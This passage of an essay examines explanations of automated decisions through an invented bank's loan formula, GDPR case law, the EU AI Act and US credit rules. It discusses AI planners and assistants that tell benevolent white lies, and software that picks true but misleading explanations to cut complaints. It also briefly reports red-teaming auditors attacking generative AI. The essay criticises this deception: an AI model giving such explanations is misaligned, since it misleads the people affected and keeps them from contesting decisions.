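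An insurer in the same interviews tried examples instead. It wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the computation was too slow. The drivers it found were also mostly outliers who influenced everyone's premium, so they had little in common with the customer.

People affected by a system also ask questions that no explanation of a single decision could answer. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little knowledge of AI, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retirees and care workers. Each person could ask about one of two systems, an algorithm for predicting employment or a health wristband, before voting on whether to adopt it. They asked 51 questions about the system's errors, limitations and reliability, 28 about how it would fit into existing structures, including what could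 be done about errors, and 18 about the intention behind it. The question bank by Liao and colleagues had included none of the 13 types of question about a system's context and use.

Only six questions asked how the system would handle a particular case. But the participants were voting on a proposed system and none had just been refused by it, so the low number doesn't show that people care little about individual decisions. Participants who saw high risks in the system asked about the motives for introducing it, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. A bank that explains only its formula may therefore disappoint the applicants who distrust it most.

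Asking people whether they understand a system is a poor test of whether they do. Only four of 24 participants said they didn't understand the system well before Schmude and colleagues explained it, and only one said so afterwards. Yet one participant, reading a question about the system's training data, thought it meant the system's input. A better test would be to give people a fictional applicant's record containing a mistake and see whether the explanation helps them find it.

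Advice needs a separate test, which the bank can do by rerunning the application with the suggested change. It should go through the whole process, not just the formula, since a blacklist could still block an applicant who scores 20. Advice that was correct when given can also become useless if the bank changes its formula before the applicant raises her income.

A good explanation also does not guarantee that anyone will act on a complaint. Gilpin and colleagues note that a system can explain a decision without identifying who is responsible for it or allowing anyone to correct it. An applicant who finds a wrong entry needs someone at the bank with the authority to change it, regardless of what the law entitles her to know.

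### Auditors and regulators

An auditor wants to know whether the system as a whole behaves acceptably and whether its owner's claims about it are true. Explanations of single decisions are weak evidence on either question. Suppose the bank quietly deducts 10 points from everyone in one postcode. For an applicant who lives elsewhere, an explanation that cites income and years in the job is faithful, but even a thousand explanations like it would not reveal the deduction. The auditor therefore has to choose the cases, and ideally would run pairs of applications that differ only in postcode.

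Bhatt and colleagues describe financial companies where every deployed model must pass an internal audit. In its guidance, the US Federal Reserve asks for evidence that the model is conceptually sound, monitoring while it is in use, and comparisons of its predictions with actual outcomes. Explanations help mainly with showing conceptual soundness. The companies also wanted to make small changes to inputs and look for unexpectedly large changes in the output, which can reveal an unstable model.

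Outside auditors first have to get access. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) reviews arguments that auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs may miss what they need to test a developer's claims. They may need controlled access to the model's parameters, internal activity or development records. But the paper warns that access alone doesn't provide usable evidence. Auditors must support each conclusion with sufficient, relevant evidence, and critics of early audits under the EU's Digital Services Act found that formal reports could be weak when the criteria were vague. Tools that describe a model's internal activity in readable terms don't remove the problem, because somebody still has to check the descriptions.

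People who must act on an audit need to know how the auditors worked. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors tried to make generative AI misbehave, with and without help from AI agents. The help raised the average success rate of their attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%, so a report of few failures may only mean that the auditors lacked good tools. The researchers then showed the audit records to four practitioners who work on responsible AI. The practitioners asked what the audit had covered, how the auditors had produced each finding, and whether a successful attack would still work after a fix. Four people are a very small sample, but a bank would plausibly need the same information. If an audit finds that the formula treated 12 applicants unfairly, the bank can conclude little without knowing how many applicants the auditor looked at and how they were chosen.

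*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026), on automated checks of whether websites are accessible to disabled people, recommends that reports separate what the system observed, what the standard requires and how the model interpreted the observation. For the bank, the observation might be that two applications identical except for postcode scored 16 and 6. The requirement might be a rule against ethnic discrimination, and the interpretation might be that postcode stands in for ethnicity. An auditor could accept the observation and the requirement but dispute the interpretation. The paper also recommends keeping contrary evidence and failed checks in reports, and warns that a fluent explanation may be especially persuasive when it uses the standard's vocabulary. It suggests comparing reports that give only a verdict, reports that add an explanation and reports that link to the evidence.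 Until someone runs that comparison, the idea that linked evidence makes auditors more accurate is a reasonable guess.

### When the groups' needs conflict

An explanation that helps an applicant can also help a competitor or a fraudster. Martens and colleagues note that even one counterfactual, such as that an income above $3,000 would have changed the decision, reveals the bank's threshold. In another of their examples, a card company explains that it flagged a payment because the amount was round, or because it came from China within ten hours of a shop purchase in the United States. Fraudsters then avoid round amounts and space out their transactions.

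The card company has a much stronger case for secrecy than the bank. A thief who avoids round amounts steals just as much as before, while an applicant who raises her income becomes better able to repay. Debt falls in between, since she could pay off half of it the week before applying and borrow it again the week after. A lender worried about gaming should therefore ask which features people can change without changing what those features are supposed to measure, and withhold detail only about those. Even this limited secrecy can harm honest customers, because a traveller whose card stops working abroad gets as little explanation as a thief would.

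Explanations that draw on other people's data put those people's privacy at risk. If the bank tells an applicant why it approved her neighbour, it discloses the neighbour's finances. The bank could protect the neighbour by comparing the applicant with an invented person, but she could not then check whether the bank treats real people consistently. An auditor with access to both files could check this for her. Repeated explanations can also leak information. Martens and colleagues imagine a hospital technician who requests several explanations for one anonymous patient. Each explanation mentions different features, such as age, family history or genetic markers, and together they let him recognise a colleague and learn of her genetic risk.

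Developers and regulators may also need more detail than an applicant can follow. The bank can write a different version for each group, but it could then leave embarrassing parts out of the applicants' version, and an applicant who sees only her own letter couldn't tell. The bank should therefore generate every version from the same record of the decision and let auditors compare a random sample of letters with those records.

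## What does the law require an explanation to contain?

A court in Vienna had to decide how much a credit-scoring company must tell a woman whom a mobile phone operator had turned away. It referred the question to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) sets out in detail what an automated decision-maker must tell the people it refuses.

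### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The contract would have cost the customer, called CK in the judgment, €10 a month. The operator refused it because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her creditworthiness automatically and found it insufficient.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) also lets the person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

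Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a score, and the operator had made the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the Court had addressed this situation in 2023, in a case about the German scoring company SCHUFA. The Court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the person.

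Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold the rest. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand the score. The company told her nothing more, but the city authorities refused to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had already complied. CK then went to the Vienna court, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed her personal data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data would get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the other information.

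According to the information from Dun & Bradstreet, her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on profiling that rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information was false. It pointed out that the right would be useless if companies could answer with incorrect information.

### What the Court required

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used, and it must be concise and intelligible. The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, not in the articles she relied on. The Court inferred the right from the articles' purpose, since people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

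Sending her the algorithm would not have been enough, because the Court ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. It also ruled that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining. A bank that uses a neural network therefore can't just send the applicant its parameters, or refuse to explain because nobody understands them. The invented bank's one-line formula is simple, so the bank could reasonably include it in a letter and explain what it meant for the applicant.

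The Court then suggests that the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far a change in her data would have altered the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The Court doesn't require it, and in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says only that it "could in particular be appropriate". The Court also doesn't say which changes a company should mention, or how many. But mentioning only one would probably not satisfy the rest of the judgment, because "an income of 48 would have been enough" doesn't reveal that the invented bank also used debt and years in the job. A letter that listed all three recorded figures, with a sufficient change to each, would be safer.

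The Court's demands differ from Miller's account of good explanation mainly in how much an explanation may leave out. Miller's explainer picks one or two causes that suit the listener, whereas the Court reads the GDPR as requiring "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles. A bank that cited only the most unusual cause might satisfy the applicant and still break the law. The Court is closer to Miller on dialogue, because it ties the explanation to CK's right to reply.

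The comparison with a neighbour who got the loan is harder to obtain, because it involves another person's data. The expert's list of scores raised the same problem, and the company also claimed trade secrecy. When disclosure might reveal another person's data or a trade secret, the Court requires the company to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. The card company that fears helping fraudsters can therefore argue for secrecy without publishing its rules.

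### A second European right, with an uncertain start

The GDPR right covers solely automated decisions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of decisions in which a human may have taken part. Its Article 86, which RGPD reproduces in *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A loan applicant could therefore ask for an explanation even if a loan officer had read the score and made the decision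 herself.

The law firm Steptoe lists the exceptions to the Article 86 right in *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*. The right doesn't cover safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. EU or national law can restrict it further, and it doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right. Because of this last exception, people refused by a fully automated system will mostly have to use the GDPR. In a commentary, AlgoSoc therefore expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 doesn't mention comparisons or changes to the input, so deployers have considerable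 freedom in what they provide.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Article 86 still formally applies from the Act's general date of application, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* gives as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

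However, those sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear how the right can work without them. The amended Article 111, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, is a bigger obstacle. The Act will apply to operators of most high-risk systems that were in service before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly from then on. Read literally, this exempts every credit model that a private bank is using now. An applicant refused credit in October 2026 may therefore have a right under Article 86 that no bank yet has to honour. A court might read the provisions more generously, but for now the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

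### American reasons for refusal

American law requires a shorter explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, or to tell them that they can request reasons. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must give the principal reasons. They can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, so "You scored 16 and needed 20" would not be enough. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and that the lender must not leave out a principal one. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" would be enough.

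A lender can thus comply without revealing its threshold or any change that would have secured the loan. The reasons are still contrastive, because the lender needs a comparison to decide which ones are "principal". The commentary accepts various methods and describes two for scoring systems. In both, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. That average can be for all applicants or only for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

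Suppose applicants who just pass at the invented bank earn 46, owe 7.5 and have been 1.5 years in their jobs, on average. The points are then:

| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | −8 | 4 | 16 |
| Average of all applicants | 25 | −12 | 10 | 23 |
| Average of those who just passed | 23 | −6 | 3 | 20 |

Compared with all applicants, she loses six points on years in the job and five on income. Compared with those who just passed, she loses three on income and two on debt, and gains one on years in the job. The bank's letter could therefore cite her short employment or her debt, depending on the comparison, and be accurate either way. The bank wouldn't have to disclose which comparison it used, so she couldn't tell why one factor appeared and another didn't.

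The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders had to meet these duties even if their models were too complex to explain. It also warned, in a footnote, that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate these explanations. In Circular 2023-03, it added that lenders could not tick the closest reason on the regulation's sample form if it didn't describe the actual reason.

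The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. Its notice in the Federal Register, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), also covers many other kinds of guidance. Withdrawing a circular doesn't repeal the Act, Regulation B or its commentary, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. But they no longer have the agency's statement that an approximate explanation needs validation, which was the part of the guidance that dealt most directly with false explanations of machine-learning models.

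### Do these rules forbid a plausible falsehood?

Regulation B comes closest to expressly banning deceptive explanations. A lender that cites "employment stability" when its model doesn't use it has not described a factor actually scored, however sensible the reason sounds. The regulation excuses inadvertent errors, meaning mechanical, electronic or clerical ones that occur despite reasonable precautions. A lender that never tested its explanation method could hardly claim this exception.

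The GDPR leads to the same result. The Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure "actually" applied, which an invented reason doesn't provide, and told Dun & Bradstreet to explain how the actual profiling had reached its result. It was less clear about who has to check that the explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can verify that the decision was really based on it. The Court of Justice considered this together with other questions and never answered it directly. It said only that people can check their personal data under the general right of access, which would show CK whether her date of birth was right but not whether the company had told the truth about its method. The Vienna court had also asked whether an authority that receives trade secrets must verify the company's account. The Court of Justice told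 that authority to balance the interests involved and didn't mention verification. Data protection authorities have the power to demand all the information they need, so they could check if they chose to.

None of these rules, including those from the Court of Justice and Regulation B, specifies how accurate a simplified explanation must be. Anyone can tell whether the invented bank's formula used a stated factor, but two reputable methods may rank a neural network's factors differently.

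Article 86 of the AI Act is weaker still, because it requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful" but not explicitly accurate. A court would probably refuse to call a false explanation meaningful, but it would have to infer the requirement of accuracy. The Act is much more explicit about giving false information to officials. The Digital Omnibus provides for fines on companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to requests for information from the AI Office, the EU body that supervises certain AI systems.

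Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when three conditions are met. The technique must aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. And that must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the original bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. The exemption for older high-risk systems doesn't affect them.

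A chatbot that invented reasons to talk people out of contesting the loss of their homes might meet all these conditions, but the usual false explanation would not. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low when the real reason was her postcode, she may give up an appeal she could have won. She would still have to show that the lie changed her decision and that the harm was significant. It is also unclear whether "purposefully" applies to deceptive techniques as well as manipulative ones. If it does, the ban would not cover a bank that carelessly used an unfaithful explanation method.

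Consumer-protection law covers some of the remaining cases. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from giving consumers false information, or misleading them with true information, if this is likely to change their decision about a transaction. But the deception must concern a listed subject, such as the product, its price or the consumer's rights, and the reason for a past refusal isn't obviously on the list. Giving up a data protection complaint also may not count as a decision about a transaction.

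In the United States, federal law prohibits deceptive practices in consumer finance. A statement usually counts as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. This test doesn't require intent, so it suits careless explanations better than Article 5 does. However, only public authorities can enforce the Consumer Financial Protection Act, so a deceived applicant can't sue under it. The CFPB has withdrawn its 2022 guidance on how states can enforce the Act, but their power to do so comes from the Act itself.

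All these rules depend heavily on someone noticing that an explanation is false. CK had reason to be suspicious because the company's information made her look like a good customer. If the company had told her that her income was too low, she might well have believed it, and the Vienna court would have had no contradiction to investigate.

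## When is a simplified explanation a deception?

The legal rules do not specify how far a simplified explanation may depart from the model. Nobody can use a complete account of a large neural network, so every usable explanation leaves something out. We therefore need to determine which omissions and distortions are wrong.

### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which have the highest fidelity their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some fidelity to suit what people prefer, know or expect. Herman uses "persuasive" broadly, so the term is not in itself a criticism. Some researchers, for example, fit a decision tree with 40 levels of questions and then cut it to 10 so that people can follow it, and by her definition that cut makes the explanation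 persuasive.

Herman criticises how researchers judge explanations. People understand a model better and trust it more when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong and explanations are tested by people's approval, at some point explanations will score higher for agreeing with the mistake, even as they become less faithful to the model. Researchers mostly publish the methods that score best, and others imitate them, so a whole field could drift towards pleasing explanations without anyone intending it. This is a prediction, since Herman's paper reports no experiment.

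She proposes two remedies. One is to work in separate steps, first producing the most faithful explanation and only then adapting it to people, so that anyone can measure what the second step cost. The other is to include people's expectations openly in the calculation, by adding a penalty for surprising them:

penalty = C × sum over cases of (what the person expects − what the explanation predicts)²

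C is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the person trusts her own judgement over the explanation. Suppose a designer compares two simplified explanations on 100 loan applications and counts one point for each disagreement, whether with the model or with the person:

| Explanation | Disagrees with the model | Disagrees with the person | Total if C = 0 | Total if C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 5 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
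| Familiar | 12 | 4 | 12 | 14 |

With C at 0.5, the designer would choose the familiar explanation, although it gets the model wrong more than twice as often. To use the formula, the designer has to write down how much fidelity to give up, but the person who receives the explanation still doesn't see that number.

Herman asked when it is unethical to manipulate an explanation to persuade people, but she didn't answer. Gilpin and colleagues answered that it is "fundamentally unethical" to win people's trust with a simplified explanation whose limits they can't understand. They consider it worse if the explanation is optimised to hide undesirable features of the system.

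Gilpin and colleagues object to seeking people's trust while leaving them unable to see where a description fails. They don't object to simplifying in itself, and they count gaining users' trust among the proper purposes of explanation. Their objection doesn't cover a bank that shortens its letters to save paper and misleads applicants by accident.

### Why it is wrong to mislead people about a decision

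There are at least three separate reasons why explanations must not deceive, and they don't all rule out the same explanations. One, given by Gilpin and colleagues, is that users may "justifiably" reach dangerous or unfounded conclusions. "Justifiably" is the right word, because someone who relies on an explanation she has no reason to doubt hasn't made a mistake.

People cannot contest a decision if they believe a false reason for it. An applicant can correct a wrong figure only if she knows the bank used it. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer can discourage people from questioning an unjustifiable decision by offering a rational-sounding basis for it. They think the risk is greatest when the explanation is meant to foster trust.

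A convincing explanation can also make people rely on a system that doesn't deserve their trust. In *Black Box Medicine and Transparency*, Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020) discuss a survey in which only 7% of consumers trusted algorithmic diagnosis tools. That figure may be about right if the tools' diagnoses are often wrong. A hospital could try to raise it with reassuring explanations, but Ordish and colleagues call it "pernicious" to seek trust without trustworthiness. They follow the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that the point of transparency is to give people the evidence they need to place or refuse trust intelligently.

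Finally, deceiving someone disrespects her judgement. When you give someone a reason, you invite her to assess it, and a liar uses that assessment to get a result he chose in advance. Deceiving the applicant would be wrong even if the bank was right to refuse her and she had no chance of winning an appeal.

Misleading explanations make it harder for people to contest decisions and to rely on them sensibly. Those harms depend on what people end up believing, so a careless explanation can do as much harm as a lie. Disrespect depends mainly on what the explainer was trying to do. Anyone who accepts all three reasons not to deceive therefore can't define the wrong by intention alone or by effect alone.

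### Four letters about one refusal

Suppose that the applicant whom the invented bank refused owes only 5, while the bank's records say 10. With the correct figure she would score 20 − 4 + 4 = 20 and get the loan. She doesn't know about the error, and the bank sends her one of these letters:

- Simplified, with its limits stated: "Your income of 40 was one of the main reasons. We also counted a debt of 10 and 2 years in your job, and a different figure for either could have changed the result."
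- Simplified, without its limits: "We refused your application because you earn only 40."
- True, but selected to mislead: "We would have approved your application if you had been in your job for four years." The bank knows that its debt records are unreliable and chose this sentence so that applicants wouldn't check them.
- Invented: "We refused your application because your employer's industry is in decline." The formula has no term for this.

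The letter that lists all three figures gives her what she needs to spot the wrong debt and complain. It leaves out the weights and the threshold, so she can't work out her score, but it doesn't suggest anything false about them. She might still misread it, perhaps by assuming that debt hardly counts because income is listed first. The letter would then have misled her, but the bank wouldn't have wronged her if it had taken reasonable care over the wording. If the bank later learned that many applicants misread the letter in the same way and kept sending it, it could no longer claim to have taken reasonable care.

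The letter that mentions only income says nothing false, since an income of 48 would have been enough. But the applicant will probably conclude that nothing else counted and never look at her debt. The bank may not have intended this. Perhaps its template has room for only one line. The letter is still wrong because the bank was negligent: it could easily have foreseen her conclusion and prevented it with one more sentence. The same words would be harmless shorthand between two loan officers who both know the formula, so one can't tell from a sentence alone whether it misleads.

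Explaining a decision responsibly may take more than following published advice on good explanations. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people tend to overtrust explanations and over-rely on systems that seem transparent, which leaves them vulnerable even to explanations that follow best practice.

The letter about four years in the job is as true as the letter about income and leaves out just as much. It is wrong because the bank meant to deceive the applicant, and it would still be wrong if she checked her debt anyway and got the loan.

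Intent is harder to identify when software chooses the letter. Suppose the bank has a program that tests several true explanations and keeps the one that leads to the fewest complaints. The program might well select the sentence about four years, even though nobody at the bank thought about debt records. This seems deceptive too, because the bank chose a target that can be met by creating false beliefs as easily as true ones, and the selected letters reduce complaints by keeping people from noticing errors. The bank becomes responsible, at the latest, when it sees which letters the program selects and why.

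An employee who gives the invented reason while knowing that the formula ignores the employer's industry is lying, and that is wrong whether or not the applicant believes it. A text generator might give the same reason because it sounds plausible. The bank is then negligent if it never checked the generator against the formula. If the bank did check carefully and this was a rare failure, it made an honest mistake and owes the applicant a correction. She is equally badly off in each case, because she doesn't check the debt and may start looking for a job in another industry.

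An explanation's effect determines whether it misleads, even though blaming the explainer also requires intent or carelessness. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, classes the careless cases as unintentional deception. "Misleading" is a better word, since "deception" usually implies that someone wanted the false belief. But Tekkesinoglu is right to consider technical limits, people's biases and organisations' priorities as well as malice. For example, a bank that rewards staff for reducing complaints and never tests what applicants understand can mislead thousands of people even if none of its staff lie.

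### Does every explanation deceive, since every explanation simplifies?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan (2024) replies in *SIDEs* that falsehood alone can't be the problem, because scientists routinely use false assumptions. Philosophers call these intentional distortions idealisations. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that gas particles don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists can add corrections for the interactions, and each further correction contributes less. At high pressure, where the law fails, they use a different one.

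Sullivan contrasts this with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. The model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption. According to Sullivan, the institute had made the assumption to save computation, so the case resembles the letter that mentions only income.

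Sullivan separates good idealisations from bad ones with a rule borrowed from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Under this rule, an explanation may distort only what makes no difference to the thing it explains. The bank therefore can't leave out the applicant's debt, because halving it would reverse the decision. But it could leave debt out of a letter to someone who owes nothing, since no reduction could help that person.

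Researchers disagree about whether current methods pass. Sullivan reports that Fleisher thinks feature attribution does, because it simplifies while picking out the features that made a difference. In her own analysis, she finds that the leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail. She also mentions tests in which the best attribution method agreed with the model only about 85% of the time. She would accept that this figure doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on which cases make up the other 15%. If they are mostly applicants close to the threshold, the explanation is least reliable for the people whose complaints are most likely to succeed.

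The rule also needs to specify what the explanation is for. Sullivan lists purposes as different as understanding a model and contesting its decisions, and a detail that makes no difference to one may be essential to the other. This affects how to assess *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, in which Zerilli defends idealised explanations more boldly. He argues that if a town council banned tall buildings, residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that weighed with the majority than from scans of the members' brains during the debate. He thinks a brief explanation is often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified if it lets people predict the system's outputs much better than chance.

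Researchers found that they could predict the scores of an American tool for assessing offenders from just a person's age and number of previous convictions, although the tool used 137 variables. An explanation that cited only those two would be brief, predict well, and be a good basis for discussing whether the tool is worth its price. But it would not tell a prisoner that a mistake in one of the other 135 variables had affected their score.

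Zerilli concedes that some post-hoc explanations mislead, but denies that idealisation itself makes them misleading. This is compatible with a requirement not to deceive, which permits distortions that are harmless for the recipient's purposes or that she knows about. Mittelstadt and colleagues want anyone who explains a decision with an approximation to tell the people affected about the approximation's limits, including which part of the model it covers and why the explainer chose that part.

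Naveed and colleagues, whose participants preferred ChatGPT's reasons to highlighted words, describe a dilemma between faithful explanations that nobody can use and user-friendly ones only loosely tied to what the model did. They question whether matching the causes of the model's decision is enough to make an explanation good, and point to theories that judge it by the meaning people take from it in a particular practice. But people can object when they are refused a loan, and an explanation that leads them to challenge the wrong figure fails by that standard too. The dilemma is real for large networks, but when the model is a short formula, the letter with all three figures avoids it.

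### Is it wrong to persuade people on purpose?

Designers of recommender systems, which suggest films, music or products, openly try to persuade. Sharma and Cosley (2013), in *Do Social Explanations Work?*, cite a list by Tintarev and colleagues of desirable qualities in explanations, which includes persuasiveness alongside transparency and trustworthiness. In an earlier study, Herlocker and colleagues compared 21 ways of explaining film recommendations by asking people how likely they were to see the film.

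Sharma and Cosley showed 237 people musicians they didn't know, each with a line saying, for example, how many of their friends liked the musician. They asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to check the musician out. The average rating was 2.71 when the line named a close friend and gave the number of other friends who liked the musician, and 2.08 when it named a friend picked at random. At least three days later, 175 of them listened to some of the music. How much they liked it had little to do with their earlier ratings, so the lines had persuaded people slightly without helping them choose.

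All the lines were true, but some did not explain the recommendation. Sharma and Cosley chose every musician from those the participant's friends liked, then assigned the types of line at random. So a line giving the musician's total number of Facebook fans was accurate but had nothing to do with why the musician appeared.

Forbidding simplified explanations of music recommendations would be excessive. The listener loses a few minutes at most, and she can judge the music for herself, whereas a refused applicant can't rerun the decision to check whether the stated reason was the real one. But if a recommender displays "because you listened to jazz" when a record company paid for the placement, the stated reason is false, and giving it is still a small wrong despite the low stakes.

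An explanation can persuade people without deceiving them. For example, a loan officer might persuade an applicant that a refusal was fair by showing her the correct figures and the rule. Bilgic and Mooney, whose work Sharma and Cosley build on, distinguish promotion, which gets people to choose an item, from satisfaction, which helps them judge accurately whether they will like it. A designer who measures only promotion can't tell honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion.

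### May a machine lie for someone's benefit?

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), by Chakraborti and colleagues, describes a planning program that is allowed to correct a user's beliefs only with facts from its own model. Without this restriction, they noted, the program could give explanations it "knows are not true". They thought this raised significant ethical concerns but was also an interesting research problem.

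*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) reports a survey of 147 people about such lies. The participants imagined searching a building for victims after an earthquake. A teammate wonders why the route is so roundabout, since the old map shows a direct way through a door on the left. The true explanation has to mention several places blocked by rubble, because the route makes sense only when the teammate knows about all of them. It would be quicker to say, falsely, that the door is blocked.

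Participants leaned towards accepting the lie. About 60% approved when a person was lying to a robot. The approval disappeared when participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, except where the teammate was a robot. Across all the scenarios, which included other kinds of manipulation, participants split into two camps over whether it was acceptable to mislead a teammate for the greater good.

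Approval in a survey doesn't show that the lie is permissible. Support fell when the teammate would find out, which suggests that participants expected the teammate to object. In the version with two people, participants also judged the lie from the liar's point of view. The lie could do harm that the questions didn't mention. A teammate who believes that the door is blocked may avoid it later while carrying an injured person to safety.

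Participants in the same study also considered a better alternative, which was to say that the left and right blocks have no connection in the upper part of the map. This is true and about as short as the lie, although the planner didn't reason in those terms. When both teammates were human, more than half of participants favoured this explanation and only 15% opposed it. It would mislead someone who wanted to know how the program searches for routes, but it accurately answers the teammate's question, which is why this route is necessary. Lack of time is a good reason to be brief, but it rarely makes a false explanation necessary.

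Some benevolent lies are meant to change people's behavior rather than save time. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to make its user eat healthily. A bank might tell our applicant that her debt was the only reason for its decision, hoping that she would pay it off. Miller similarly suggests that a less likely explanation may be better if it gets people to act in some positive way.

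A lie of this kind might help. But the explainer decides what counts as help, and the person can't object to a plan she doesn't know about. Once she learns that the assistant lies for her own good, she has reason to doubt its true warnings. An assistant meant to improve her diet can instead give her true facts about it and reminders she has asked for. In an emergency, a lie might be justified because it saves a life, but the explainer would have to defend it afterwards as an exception. It wouldn't justify designing an assistant to lie whenever a program calculates a benefit.

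In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) are unsure whether AI systems should tell white lies, though they grant that people use them to get along. They propose that systems should understand people's beliefs and emotions without exploiting them "with intent to cause harm". This standard is too weak for explanations of decisions, because the assistant and the well-meaning bank would both meet it.

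### People invent reasons too

Zerilli also argues that fairness means holding humans and machines to the same standard. If a brief statement of reasons is good enough when an official decides, it should normally be good enough when a machine decides instead. He accepts that people's stated reasons may rarely let anyone predict their choices, and says that explanations of machine decisions need only be as useful for prediction.

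This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a perfect account from a machine and none from a loan officer. But it doesn't excuse a machine's false reasons, because we don't excuse false reasons from officials. Zerilli himself imagines a parole officer who stands to gain from a prisoner's release and hides that interest. He says the officer's decisions will remain obscure until the true motive is known.

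He adds that we can assume good faith in the machine learning systems he discusses, because they are too simple to have hidden motives. But the bank that selects the explanation can have hidden motives even if its model is simple. Developers of language models already write rules requiring their models to be honest.

We also have reason to expect more from the bank than from a person. Someone who sincerely misremembers why she made a choice may have no way to discover the mistake. A bank can store the inputs and model version, then rerun the case to test whether the stated reason affected the decision. It also sends the same kind of letter to thousands of people, so one carelessly written template does more damage than one official's faulty memory.

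### What the requirement forbids and permits

The requirement applies to whoever designs, selects or sends an explanation. It forbids them to:

- give as a reason something that did not affect the decision, if they know this or haven't taken reasonable care to find out
- choose, arrange or word true statements so that the recipient will believe something false about the decision
- leave out a limitation when they should foresee that the recipient will draw a false conclusion that matters for what she needs to do
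- choose explanations for how convincing or reassuring they are without checking that they are true of the model
- keep using an explanation after learning that it regularly misleads people.

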